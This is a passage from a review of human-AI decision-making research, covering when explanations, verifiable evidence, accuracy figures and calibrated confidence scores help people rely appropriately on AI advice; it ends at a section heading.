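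The missing premise suggests that explanations should work better on familiar subjects. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, had 782 people predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years and 561 predict whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. In each of the main study's 32 rounds, participants made a prediction, saw the model's, and predicted again. One group saw no explanations, and four groups each saw a different kind: each feature's overall importance, each feature's contribution to the current prediction, similar cases, or counterfactuals, which describe changes that would have altered the prediction.

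Wang and Yin tested separately whether people understood the model, noticed when it was uncertain, and trusted it when they should. On the forest task, many of the explanations achieved none of the three. Results were better on the reoffending task, but counterfactuals did not seem to improve trust there either, even though they resemble the way people explain decisions to each other. The difference between the tasks fits the idea that users need their own knowledge of the subject to benefit from an explanation. However, Wang and Yin used only two tasks, which differed in more than familiarity, and people may know less about reoffending than they claim.

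Separate tests are useful because an explanation can succeed on one and fail on another. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found that its explanations did not improve reliance, and suggests this may be because they helped people understand the AI but not recognise its uncertainty. Participants were not asked how well they understood the explanations, so this remains a guess.

Chen and colleagues studied how people decide to override an AI. They had 26 people think aloud while judging either whether someone earned over $50,000 or which of five professions a biography belonged to. Participants judged 16 cases alone and then again with the AI, which was right on ten. For half of the cases they saw feature weights from LIME, and for the other half they saw the two most similar cases in the training data, with the AI's answer and the true answer for each.

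Some participants overrode the AI because they already had a strong view of the answer. One knew that truck drivers who haul private goods earn well, and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Others used what they knew about particular features. One saw that the AI had picked up the word "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct". Some recognised a limit of the AI, most often because it had got the similar cases wrong.

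People judged about 60% of cases correctly on their own, 61% to 64% when the AI's advice came with feature weights, and 71% when it came with similar cases. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their answer in 13 of 31 decisions with feature weights and 24 of 38 with similar cases. In ten decisions on the biographies where participants gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, four people disagreed with the explanation but accepted the AI's answer anyway. No group saw advice without an explanation, so the advice alone might have caused participants to give up right answers.

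Chen and colleagues' breakdown of the results suggests why showing similar cases helped. In 23 decisions, the AI had been wrong about both similar cases. It was wrong about the new case every time, and participants answered correctly in 20. In another 33 decisions, the AI was wrong after being right about both similar cases, and participants answered correctly in only 9. So this explanation helped largely by showing the AI's record on two cases, which is information about its reliability. The true answers for two similar people were also evidence about the new case.

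Users need little knowledge of the subject to use a record of this kind, so it might help novices most. The five participants who did worst alone went from 44% correct to 70% with similar cases, but only to 53% with weights. Five people is a small sample, and people picked for low scores tend to do better the next time anyway, though this applies equally to both kinds of explanation. Chen and colleagues also use the record to explain why similar cases did worse than feature-based explanations in Wang and Yin's experiment. Wang and Yin showed only cases that the model had got right, so users could not see its mistakes.

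Similar cases may be less helpful when people are not thinking aloud. Casolin and colleagues compared feature-based explanations, examples, and both together in a study with 274 participants. None improved reliance over advice alone, and people relied more on wrong advice when the explanation included examples, even though the examples seemed to make the model easier to interpret. Thinking aloud can change how people use explanations. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people talk through the fat-content decisions, most preferred the pictures to the ingredient list, as people in the prediction task had.

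### Explanations that do not match the advice

An explanation can be faithful and still fit badly with the advice, and this mismatch may be the most useful thing about it. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) asked 136 people, most with some knowledge of birds, to identify 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on half. The AI explained its answer with either a sentence describing the bird or the three most similar training images.

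The study counted an explanation as incorrect if the sentence misdescribed the species the AI had named, or if at least two of the images showed other species. An incorrect explanation can still be faithful. In one case the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, and all three images showed Tennessee warblers. The explanation was incorrect by the study's definition, but if those really were the closest images in the AI's data, it was faithful and revealed the mistake.

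Eighty-three participants were classed as experts based on a bird identification test. When these experts first answered correctly and then received wrong advice with images, they kept their answer 57% of the time if the images did not match the advice and 29% of the time if they did. Matching images also made both experts and non-experts more likely to switch to correct advice, by 26 percentage points among non-experts. A match therefore made advice more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Errors in the sentences had much less effect, perhaps because readers have to know, for example, that a species lacks a grey head to notice that a sentence wrongly mentions one.

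Spitzer and colleagues conclude that imperfect explanations affect how well people and the AI perform together, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on reliance. Non-experts identified 49% of the birds when the images matched the advice and 37% when they didn't, but explanation correctness had no significant effect on joint accuracy in the main regression.

As in the cooking-video experiment, mismatches came equally often with right and wrong advice, so they could not help anyone spot bad advice. In ordinary use, mismatches may be more common when the advice is wrong. The AI was wrong on 255 of the 1,864 test images from which the researchers drew their photographs. If mismatched images turn up more often with those errors than with its correct answers, the experts who became suspicious of them were using a sound rule, even though the experiment's design kept it from helping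 them.

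## How an explanation lets the user check the answer

An explanation can also help with one case without teaching the user anything that helps with later cases. For example, the coloured box can lead the emergency doctor to a patch of pneumonia that she had missed but can recognise for herself.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's advice. They acknowledge that this may seem obvious, but most work on explainable AI has instead tried to describe how a model reached its output, and they think such descriptions rarely help anyone judge a particular case. Their claim covers only individual decisions, and they accept that explanations have other uses, such as debugging a model.

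### Finding an answer and checking one

Fok and Weld compare a useful explanation to what computer scientists call a certificate. Suppose 30 dots are joined by lines, and someone wants to know whether three colours are enough to colour them so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. There are 3³⁰ possible colourings, about 206 trillion, and every known method can take impractically long on large networks. But a finished colouring serves as a certificate, because anyone who receives it can check it by looking once at each line.

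Mazes have a similar gap between finding and checking. If an AI says only that a maze has a way through, the user must either solve the maze herself, which makes the AI useless, or take its word. If it also highlights a path, she can trace the path and see whether it crosses a wall. (A computer solves mazes far more easily than colouring problems, so the comparison shouldn't be pushed further than that.)

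Suppose her check never fails. She accepts the AI's answer whenever it is right, which happens in a share *a* of cases, and solves the others herself with a success rate of *h*. Together they are right in a share

*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*

of cases. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises the accuracy of a person who is right 80% of the time to 82%. If each were right 75% of the time, together they would reach 94%. The formula assumes that people do as well on the cases the AI gets wrong as on any others, which is optimistic if the same cases are hard for both.

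Many checks can confirm one answer but not its opposite. If a highlighted path crosses a wall, it doesn't solve the maze, but another path still might. The doctor can confirm pneumonia by examining the patch inside a box, but can't use a box to confirm that an X-ray is clear. A partial check may still help. Fok and Weld suspect that highlighting 90% of the path would save enough effort to be useful.

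They also imagine a maze with three exits, where the user must decide which is nearest. A path to one exit would be of little use, but they expect the shortest paths to all three would let the user compare their lengths. But drawing a path can't prove that it is the shortest unless the maze has only one way to each exit.

Highlighting parts of a text can let the user verify one answer but not another. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the user can accept the answer. Fok and Weld contrast this with an AI that wrongly classifies a film review as positive. It highlights phrases that praise the special effects, which makes the answer look right even though the review ends in disappointment.

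Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant for a single decision. If an AI guessed that a maze had a way through and a separate program then found the path, the path would be an unfaithful account of the guess but would still prove the answer. The weights of a large linear model are completely faithful, but nobody could use them to check an answer. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help a user learn, over many decisions, what an AI is good at.

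### The record of past experiments

To support the theory, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from 25 papers.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Complementary performance | Complementary performance, but also without explanations | No complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

Two of the three results in the middle column come from Bansal and colleagues, whose participants did as well with confidence scores alone.

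The pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. If verification made no difference, all five verifying explanations would fall among the eight results with complementary performance in only about one of 2,100 random shuffles. A bigger problem is that Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the outcomes had been published. Written rationales appear in both rows. For instance, they count the arguments for LSAT answers as unverifiable, although a careful reader can test an argument by following its logic.

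The tasks also differ in other ways. The five successes involve mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, and in two of them people could interact with the AI. Many of the failures involve predicting things like reoffending or stock prices. The table therefore can't separate the effect of an explanation that lets people verify the answer from the effect of a task that suits such explanations.

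Fok and Weld's table also omits some relevant results, such as the think-aloud study by Chen and colleagues, in which people who saw similar cases did better than either they or the AI did alone. Fok and Weld mention this study elsewhere as one where explanations exposed the AI's errors. It isn't a clean counterexample, because no group received advice without explanations. The table is good evidence that ordinary feature explanations rarely produce complementary performance, but much weaker evidence that only verification can.

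### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. Suppose an AI is wrong a quarter of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents. Checking is then worth at most 12.5 cents, or a quarter of a cent if the reward is one cent. An explanation that makes checking easier should lead more people to check. It should make little difference if the task is already easy, or if following the explanation takes as long as doing the task.

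They tested this in five studies with 731 people in total. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was generally right 80% of the time, about as often as people in pilot studies. When the AI was wrong, its explanation showed a path through a wall. They mainly measured the rate of misuse.

- Study 1 (340 people) compared advice alone with advice plus a highlighted path, on mazes of three sizes.
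- Study 2 added 170 people who got the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which are harder to follow.
- Study 3 added 31 people whose explanations made errors more obvious, by stopping the path at the wall or turning it blue beyond the wall.
- Study 4 (114 people) varied the bonus for each correct answer between 1 and 50 cents.
- Study 5 (76 people) measured how much pay people would give up to have an explanation.

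| Comparison | Mazes | Estimated reduction in misuse (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of advice alone | Easy (10 × 10) | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Highlighted path instead of advice alone | Medium (25 × 25) | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Highlighted path instead of advice alone | Hard (50 × 50) | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
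| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| 50-cent bonus instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The estimates appear to be in log-odds. If so, the 1.74 for hard mazes means the odds of accepting wrong advice were nearly six times as high without the highlighted path. Study 4 found the same benefit. An exploratory analysis of Study 1 found that the path also made people more accurate on hard mazes, so they weren't just rejecting more advice of every kind.

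The evidence that explanations help more as mazes get harder is weaker. The intervals for medium and hard mazes overlap, and the researchers report no direct test of the difference. The most striking result is from Study 3, where nobody who saw the blue path accepted wrong advice, but only 15 people saw it. In Study 5, people gave up about 17 more credits (out of 100) for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

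The written directions are also evidence about whether explanations act as signals. They were too tedious for most people to check, so if simply having an explanation made the AI look more reliable, they should have increased misuse. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no difference in misuse between written directions and advice alone. But they had tried to keep trust out of the experiment, for example by calling the advice "suggestions", so signalling may be stronger in other settings.

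A weakness of the cost-benefit account is that it can explain almost any null result afterwards by saying that the costs were wrong. Before the maze studies, the same team began two experiments in which an AI answered questions about Wikipedia passages and highlighted the answer in the text. This setup is close to Fok and Weld's Einstein example, but the researchers saw no sign of a large effect and stopped early. They concluded that even five paragraphs were too easy to skim. They may well be right, since many participants reported skimming or searching the text, but the researchers had expected the longer passages to be hard.

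### Hard work and hard choices

A second experiment seems at first to contradict the maze results. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 participants to identify people's professions from short biographies, with advice from an AI. About half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the advice. The researchers measured each biography's difficulty by how much people without AI advice disagreed about the profession. Highlights reduced agreement with wrong advice on easy biographies, but this benefit shrank as difficulty rose and disappeared on the hardest ones.

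The tasks in the two experiments are difficult for different reasons. A large maze takes more work than a small one, but it still has one clear answer, and a highlighted path leads to it. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it fits several professions, so highlighting "patients" doesn't help someone decide between a physician and a surgeon. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to check the AI against.

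Their evidence is modest. The effect varied with difficulty, but this variation was only just significant for agreement (p = 0.039) and not significant for accuracy (p = 0.118). When they split the biographies into easy, medium and hard groups and compared each with people's unaided answers, they found no significant difference between advice with and without highlights.

### How long people look

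Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found almost by accident that explanations can get little attention. The 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, then saw an AI's prediction and gave a final answer. One group saw no explanation. The others saw which facts about the student had mattered most to the prediction, as highlights in the data table, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

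In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on this second step. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation telling people to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who received it didn't comply. That figure probably overstates how often people neglect explanations, because the instruction came with the easiest case, where the AI's answer matched everyone's first answer and people had little reason to read on.

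People took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed, which fits the cost-benefit account. They were right 65.5% of the time alone, and the AI was right about 73% of the time. If the people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, an answer they agreed on would be right about 84% of the time, while after a disagreement the AI would be right only about 59% of the time. Checking is therefore much more useful after a disagreement, but a user who checks mainly then will rarely catch an error that she shares with the AI.

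Reading longer didn't necessarily help either. People spent four times as long on the second step with a text explanation as with none, and the text made them more likely to switch to the AI's answer. But among people with no AI experience, text led 77% to switch when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, a d′ of only about 0.11. These figures are descriptive and come from a subgroup, but they look much more like persuasion than checking. The text listed what had influenced the AI, which gave readers no way to check whether a student would drop out.

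Showing people the evidence itself may work better. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people judged whether answers that an AI had extracted from news articles were correct. Those who saw the three most relevant paragraphs were faster than those who had the whole article, and about as accurate. People who saw explanations written by a language model were also fast, but they missed more errors.

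Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found something similar when people checked the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences. They gave people only the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, on which an AI fact-checker was least confident. Showing search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, but adding the AI's verdict and confidence led people to rely on it too much. With the evidence, the combined system was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% when people worked without help and 87.7% for the AI alone. As people gained practice, however, the evidence stopped improving their accuracy.

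### Checking without understanding

Verification makes it harder to tell whether an explanation works as a signal of reliability or helps people understand the AI. Someone who traces the AI's highlighted path through a maze gets better at rejecting wrong advice, so her d′ rises, but she learns nothing about how the AI finds paths. An experimenter who considered only signaling and understanding would wrongly conclude that she understood the AI.

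A user can also understand how a model works without being able to tell whether its answer is right. A doctor who knows that her aid treats the "portable" mark as evidence of pneumonia knows to be wary of its answer on a cloudy film from a bedside patient, but she still has to work out whether the patient has pneumonia. Similarly, people who could see every weight in the apartment-price model could reproduce its estimate exactly without knowing what the apartment would sell for.

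Taking the explanation away could help distinguish understanding from checking. A user who has learned where the aid fails should still catch some of its errors, while a user who relied on the explanation to check answers should lose the benefit at once. The separation wouldn't be perfect, because a user who checks many answers also learns how often the aid is right and can use that track record even if she never thinks about how the aid works.

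Someone other than the user can check the answer. Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts verify an AI's output so that other people can rely on it without understanding the technology. For those people, the expert's approval is information about reliability, and they have to trust the expert much as they would otherwise have to trust the AI.

### Answers that nobody can check

When a judge decides whether to release a defendant, no explanation can show whether that person will reoffend. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files and 30 of them will reoffend. An aid that predicts none will reoffend is wrong about 30 of them. Because the files are identical, neither they nor the aid's explanations can help anyone tell its right predictions from its wrong ones, so d′ stays at zero within this group.

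Fok and Weld connect this to a 1986 study of human groups by Laughlin and Ellis, which found that a group could solve a mathematical problem if just one member had the answer and could demonstrate it to the others. Psychologists call such tasks intellective, and call tasks with no demonstrably correct answer judgmental. Fok and Weld classify predicting reoffending as judgmental, but it doesn't fit neatly, because a defendant either reoffends or doesn't. There is a correct answer, but it isn't known until after the decision has been made. By contrast, people may never agree on whether an online comment is toxic.

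Explanations may still help in such cases by exposing a bad rule or reminding a judge of something the model doesn't know. Wang and Yin's explanations did more for people's trust on the reoffending task than on the forest task, even though nobody could use the explanations to verify either kind of prediction. But by Fok and Weld's count, neither task produced complementary performance.

When an answer can't be checked, it is also harder to say whether someone was right to rely on an aid. If two loan applicants have identical files and only one repays, judging reliance by the outcome would make the same decision good in one case and bad in the other. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the user's strategy, and say that reliance is appropriate when the user can expect the AI to do better than she would. To judge this, she needs to know how often she and the AI are each right on similar cases.

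Doctors may want the same information even when they could check an answer, because checking takes time. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians said they had no time to study explanations for individual patients. The clinicians asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

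## What accuracy figures and confidence scores do for the user

A doctor with no time to study an AI aid's explanations can still use a number to judge its reliability. The aid's makers may state its overall accuracy, for example that it was right on 75% of 500 test X-rays. If she later learns the true diagnoses, she can track how often the aid is right. The aid may also give her a confidence score with each recommendation.

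The stated accuracy helps her decide whether to use the aid at all, but it is the same for every patient, so she can't use it to decide which recommendations to reject. A tally of the aid's successes has the same limitation, though it comes from her own patients, who may differ from those in the makers' test. A short tally can also mislead her. An aid that is right 75% of the time has about a 4% chance of getting 11 or fewer of its first 20 cases right, and about a 2% chance of getting at least 19 right. Confidence scores vary from case to case, so they can help her pick out bad advice if they tend to be lower when the advice is wrong.

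### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often advice with that score is right, so nine in ten recommendations marked 90% should be correct. Neural networks tend to be overconfident. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, trained one to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. On the 15 images in their experiment, its average confidence was 88%, but it was right on 12 (80%). A standard statistical correction lowered the average confidence to 80%.

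A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort *N* recommendations into groups with similar scores and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where *n*ₘ is the number of recommendations in group *m*. Suppose an aid marks half of its recommendations 90% and the other half 85%, but is right on 90% of the first half and only 60% of the second. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The skin-cancer network had an ECE of 0.11 before the correction and 0.06 after it.

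To be useful, the scores have to separate better advice from worse as well as have a low ECE. If an aid is right 75% of the time and gives every recommendation a score of 75%, its ECE is zero, but its user learns nothing beyond the average.

Confidence scores that are calibrated in one place may not be in another. Suppose half of the patients at one hospital have pneumonia, and the doctor's decision aid is calibrated there. A score of 88% means odds of about 7 to 1 that the patient has pneumonia. At a clinic where only one patient in ten has it, the odds before the X-ray are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. The same X-ray should then give odds of about 0.8 to 1, or a probability of 45%, but the aid will still show 88%.

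### What a good score is worth

Suppose each case has two possible answers, and a user working alone is right 83% of the time. Her aid's confidence is high in half of the cases and low in the rest, and it is right in 90% of the high-confidence cases and 60% of the low-confidence ones. Her errors are independent of the aid's errors and of its confidence.

| What the user does | Right when confidence is high | Right when confidence is low | Right overall |
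|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses her own judgement | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Always follows the aid | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Follows it when confidence is high, otherwise uses her own judgement | 90% | 83% | 86.5% |
| Follows it when confidence is high, otherwise picks the opposite answer | 90% | 40% | 65% |

If she knows only that the aid is right 75% of the time, she should always use her own judgement. With the scores, she can follow the aid on the half of the cases where it is more accurate than she is. An aid that is less accurate overall than its user can therefore help her without explaining anything. She would lose this benefit if the aid were overconfident and gave 85% confidence scores on the other half, because she would follow it there too and be right only 75% of the time.

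The scores also tell her where checking is most worthwhile. Of every 25 errors the aid makes, 20 are in the low-confidence half.

Her d′ doesn't reflect this improvement. When she uses only her own judgement, she agrees with 83% of the correct advice and 17% of the wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 1.91. When she uses the scores, these rates rise to 93% and 34%, and d′ is still 1.91, while c falls from 0 to −0.53. She agrees more only where the aid is usually right, as an experimenter would see by splitting the cases by confidence. Without that split, she appears merely to have become more willing to agree.

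The gain shrinks if the user and the aid tend to make errors on the same cases. Suppose she is right on 93% of the aid's high-confidence cases and 73% of the others. Her average is still 83%, but she now beats the aid in both groups, so the scores don't help her. Following the aid when its confidence is high would lower her accuracy to 81.5%. If she were instead right on 73% of the high-confidence cases and 93% of the others, the same strategy would raise her accuracy to 91.5%.

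She can also gain from knowing when she is likely to be right. Suppose again that errors are independent, and that she feels sure in half of the cases and is right on 96% of those and 70% of the rest. If she follows the aid only when she is unsure and its confidence is high, she will be right 88% of the time. But people often judge their own accuracy badly. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested ways to correct this, such as giving people feedback on how well their confidence matched their results. In a later experiment with AI advice, better-calibrated self-confidence improved performance and made people less likely to reject correct advice, but they accepted wrong advice as often as before.

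### Stated and observed accuracy

An accuracy figure can change how readily people follow advice even when the advice stays the same. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others were told that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on earlier data. Each figure was true of a different model, but the researchers chose 40 cases on which all four models made identical predictions.

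After the first 20 cases, everyone learned their own accuracy and the model's, which was always 80%. Before this feedback, people who had been told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than those who had been told a lower figure or none. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switching before the feedback and 1.4% after it.

People followed the model more after the feedback, even when they had expected 95% accuracy and learned that it was only 80%. Yin and colleagues think participants were comparing the model with themselves, since only 68 of the 1,994 had done as well as the model. They suggest having people try a task alone before using an aid, so that they can compare its performance with their own. Even after the feedback, no group switched to the model's answer in more than about 60% of the cases where they had disagreed with it.

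In a second experiment, 757 people were told that the model's accuracy was 60% or 90%. The stated figure still affected switching after they saw the model get every case right, but had no detectable effect after they saw it get 55% right. Disregarding the 90% figure at that point was reasonable, because a model that is right 90% of the time would almost never get only 11 of 20 cases right. In a third experiment, 1,042 people saw a model get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases right, and then all received the same predictions on the next 20. Those who had seen a better record followed the model more, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

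An accuracy figure can also make people rely on an AI more than they should. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment in which any accuracy figure increased reliance, even a figure of 50% on a task with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies could make an accuracy figure easier to understand, but that better understanding didn't necessarily improve how people relied on the AI.

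*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) added confidence scores to the speed-dating task. Each of the 1,224 participants saw scores that were either all between 50% and 80% or all between 80% and 100%. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the model got either 55% or 95% of the first 20 cases right. The table gives the effect, in standard deviations, of the higher level of each factor on the last 20 cases.

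| What differed | Belief that the predictions were right | Switching to the model's answer | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.19 | No clear effect |
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Higher confidence scores made people think the predictions were more likely to be right, but did not make them follow the predictions more often. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. They also suspect that when people were asked how likely a prediction was to be right, they started from the confidence score, since the score and the answer both used a scale from 0 to 1.

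The experiment provides little evidence on whether scores help people sort good advice from bad, because each participant saw only high scores or only low ones, and the experiment compared these two groups. The scores also weren't very informative. They came from four models, and only one of these had a statistically significant correlation between its confidence and its correctness on the 40 cases. Ignoring the scores may therefore not have made participants' decisions much worse.

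On the last 20 cases, the model was right 80% of the time for everyone, but people who had seen it do badly at first were much less willing to switch to its answer. They may have done worse by putting so much weight on the first 20 cases.

### How people use confidence scores

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) describes an experiment in which pilots benefited from confidence scores that changed with the situation. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the others saw its confidence continually updated. Those who saw the updates had fewer stalls caused by icing, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if it wasn't working.

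According to Tatasciore and colleagues, these pilots were less likely to follow the aid uncritically, but many said they always disagreed with low-confidence advice, including when it was correct. In the worked example, a user who did this would be right only 65% of the time, which is worse than either she or the aid alone. Advice that is right 60% of the time is still weak evidence for its answer, so a low score is a reason to look more closely at the case rather than to choose the opposite answer.

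People can also make poor use of a highly accurate aid. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people whether images made of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. Their aid was right 93% of the time. In the first experiment, it gave each answer with a rating of the strength of the evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". People were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, so they would have done better by copying its answer every time.

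Here d′ measures how well people told orange from blue. It was about 2 for people alone and 3 for the aid. If two judges make independent errors and combine their evidence perfectly, their joint d′ is

√(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6

which would mean being right about 96% of the time. People with the aid reached only about 2.5. The ratings seemed to add nothing, since the aid raised d′ by 0.48 in this experiment and by 0.55 in a second one with no ratings. A third experiment had ratings and awarded points for correct answers, and the gain was 0.58.

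The ratings were hard to interpret. Given how the researchers generated them, a rating of 0.3 meant a 71% chance of being right and a rating of 1 meant 95%, but participants knew only that higher was better. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) therefore tried other formats, including likelihood ratios, confidence ratings and verbal descriptions. People did about equally well with all of them.

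These null results don't show that confidence scores are useless. With an aid this accurate, perfect use of the ratings would have raised d′ by only about 0.3 more than perfect use of the answers alone, and the difference between the first two experiments was uncertain enough that the real benefit could have been almost that large. More was lost because people overruled an aid that was better than they were, and changing the format of its ratings didn't stop them.

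Alarms give a clearer case for graded information. Suppose a fault is present in one of every 20 checks, and an alarm goes off for 90% of faults but also for 10% of normal readings. About two-thirds of its alarms will be false. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, describe how some operators ignore alarms like this, which is dangerous, while others check every one, which takes time from their other work. A graded alarm separates likely faults from doubtful ones. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, found that people made fewer wrong decisions with a four-stage alarm than with a three-stage or an ordinary two-stage one.

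Cao and colleagues tested whether changing the form of a confidence score would help people use it better. Fifty people judged the 15 skin images, saw the AI's answer and then judged again. The answer came with no confidence score, the uncorrected percentage, the calibrated percentage, or the calibrated score as a frequency. Only people who saw frequencies switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was higher.

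The wording of the frequencies may have exaggerated the differences between scores. For a score of 72%, people read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar images benign and be correct on 51 of them. But if the AI gave 100 images that score, it would call all 100 benign, and 72 of those calls would be correct. Anyone who compared the 51 with the 100 would have thought the AI much less reliable than it was. The same formula turns a score of 90% into 81 in 100 and a score of 60% into 36 in 100, so a gap of 30 points becomes 45.

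Following the AI's confidence didn't protect people from its mistakes. Participants who initially disagreed with a wrong answer from the AI switched to it in 12 of 21 cases with frequencies and 8 of 18 with no score, a difference well within chance. The AI's three errors had uncorrected scores of 94%, 82% and 64%. The 94% was for a cancer that the AI called benign, although 86% of participants had recognised it as cancer. Even a well-calibrated aid will sometimes give a wrong answer a high score, and a user who relies only on the score will then accept that answer.

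Confidence scores also influenced reliance in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), in which 288 people decided on eight loan applications, most of them with an AI's help. People relied on the AI more, and with less mental effort, when its confidence was high. Cau and Spano expected the score to act as a tiebreaker once people know that an AI is fairly accurate. But a user who relaxes when the score is high is less likely to catch a confident error, so the reduced effort is a benefit only if high scores reflect high accuracy.

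### Reliability without understanding

Some philosophers argue that proven reliability is enough, even if nobody can explain how an aid reaches its answers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London points out that medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. These treatments are justified by evidence that they work. London argues that medicine should limit each system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be reliable, and shouldn't sacrifice accuracy for explainability.

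Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma argue in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021) that a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm is a reliable process, even if she cannot inspect how it works. Evidence of reliability can include formal testing, expert assessment and a history of successful use.

One reply is that an overall accuracy figure may not hold for cases unlike those in the test. Suppose a pneumonia aid is right on 95% of ordinary X-rays and 70% of bedside ones, and a fifth of the test images were bedside X-rays. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but it will be 70% on a ward where every patient is too ill to leave bed. A doctor could foresee this drop from knowing about the "portable" mark on bedside X-rays, but not from the 90% figure alone.

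London's restriction to tested uses partly answers this, and the makers could publish a separate figure for bedside X-rays. But someone has to suspect that bedside X-rays are different before anyone tests them separately. That person needs some understanding of the aid or of X-rays, but doesn't have to be the doctor using the aid. In the apartment-price experiments, for instance, the researchers foresaw the model's errors better than its users did. This suggests that developers and testers should study how an aid works and report what they learn as reliability figures for particular kinds of case.

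Another reply is that a doctor is responsible for her decision about a particular patient, and she can't explain to the patient why she chose a treatment just by saying that her aid is usually right. Durán and Jongsma partly agree, saying that reliability can justify believing a result but is not enough to justify acting on it, because the right action also depends on other things, such as what the patient wants.

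The demand for a reason is harder to defend when it concerns the diagnosis itself, because doctors already treat individual patients based on trials that show only how often a treatment works. An explanation that merely makes the aid's advice look sensible would give the doctor something to tell her patient, but it wouldn't make the diagnosis any more likely to be right. If the aid is right more often than she is and she can't tell its good advice from its bad, overruling it will make her diagnoses worse on average, even if she finds her own reasoning easier to defend.

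## Experiments that vary reliability and reasoning information together

The emergency doctor's display shows both a confidence score and a box around the suspicious patch. Designers who offer both usually assume that they complement each other. To test this, researchers have to vary the two separately in one experiment and see whether people do better with both than with the more useful one alone. Few have done this, and Tatasciore and colleagues knew of no earlier experiment that varied transparency together with a confidence score for each case.

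### Three ways the two could combine

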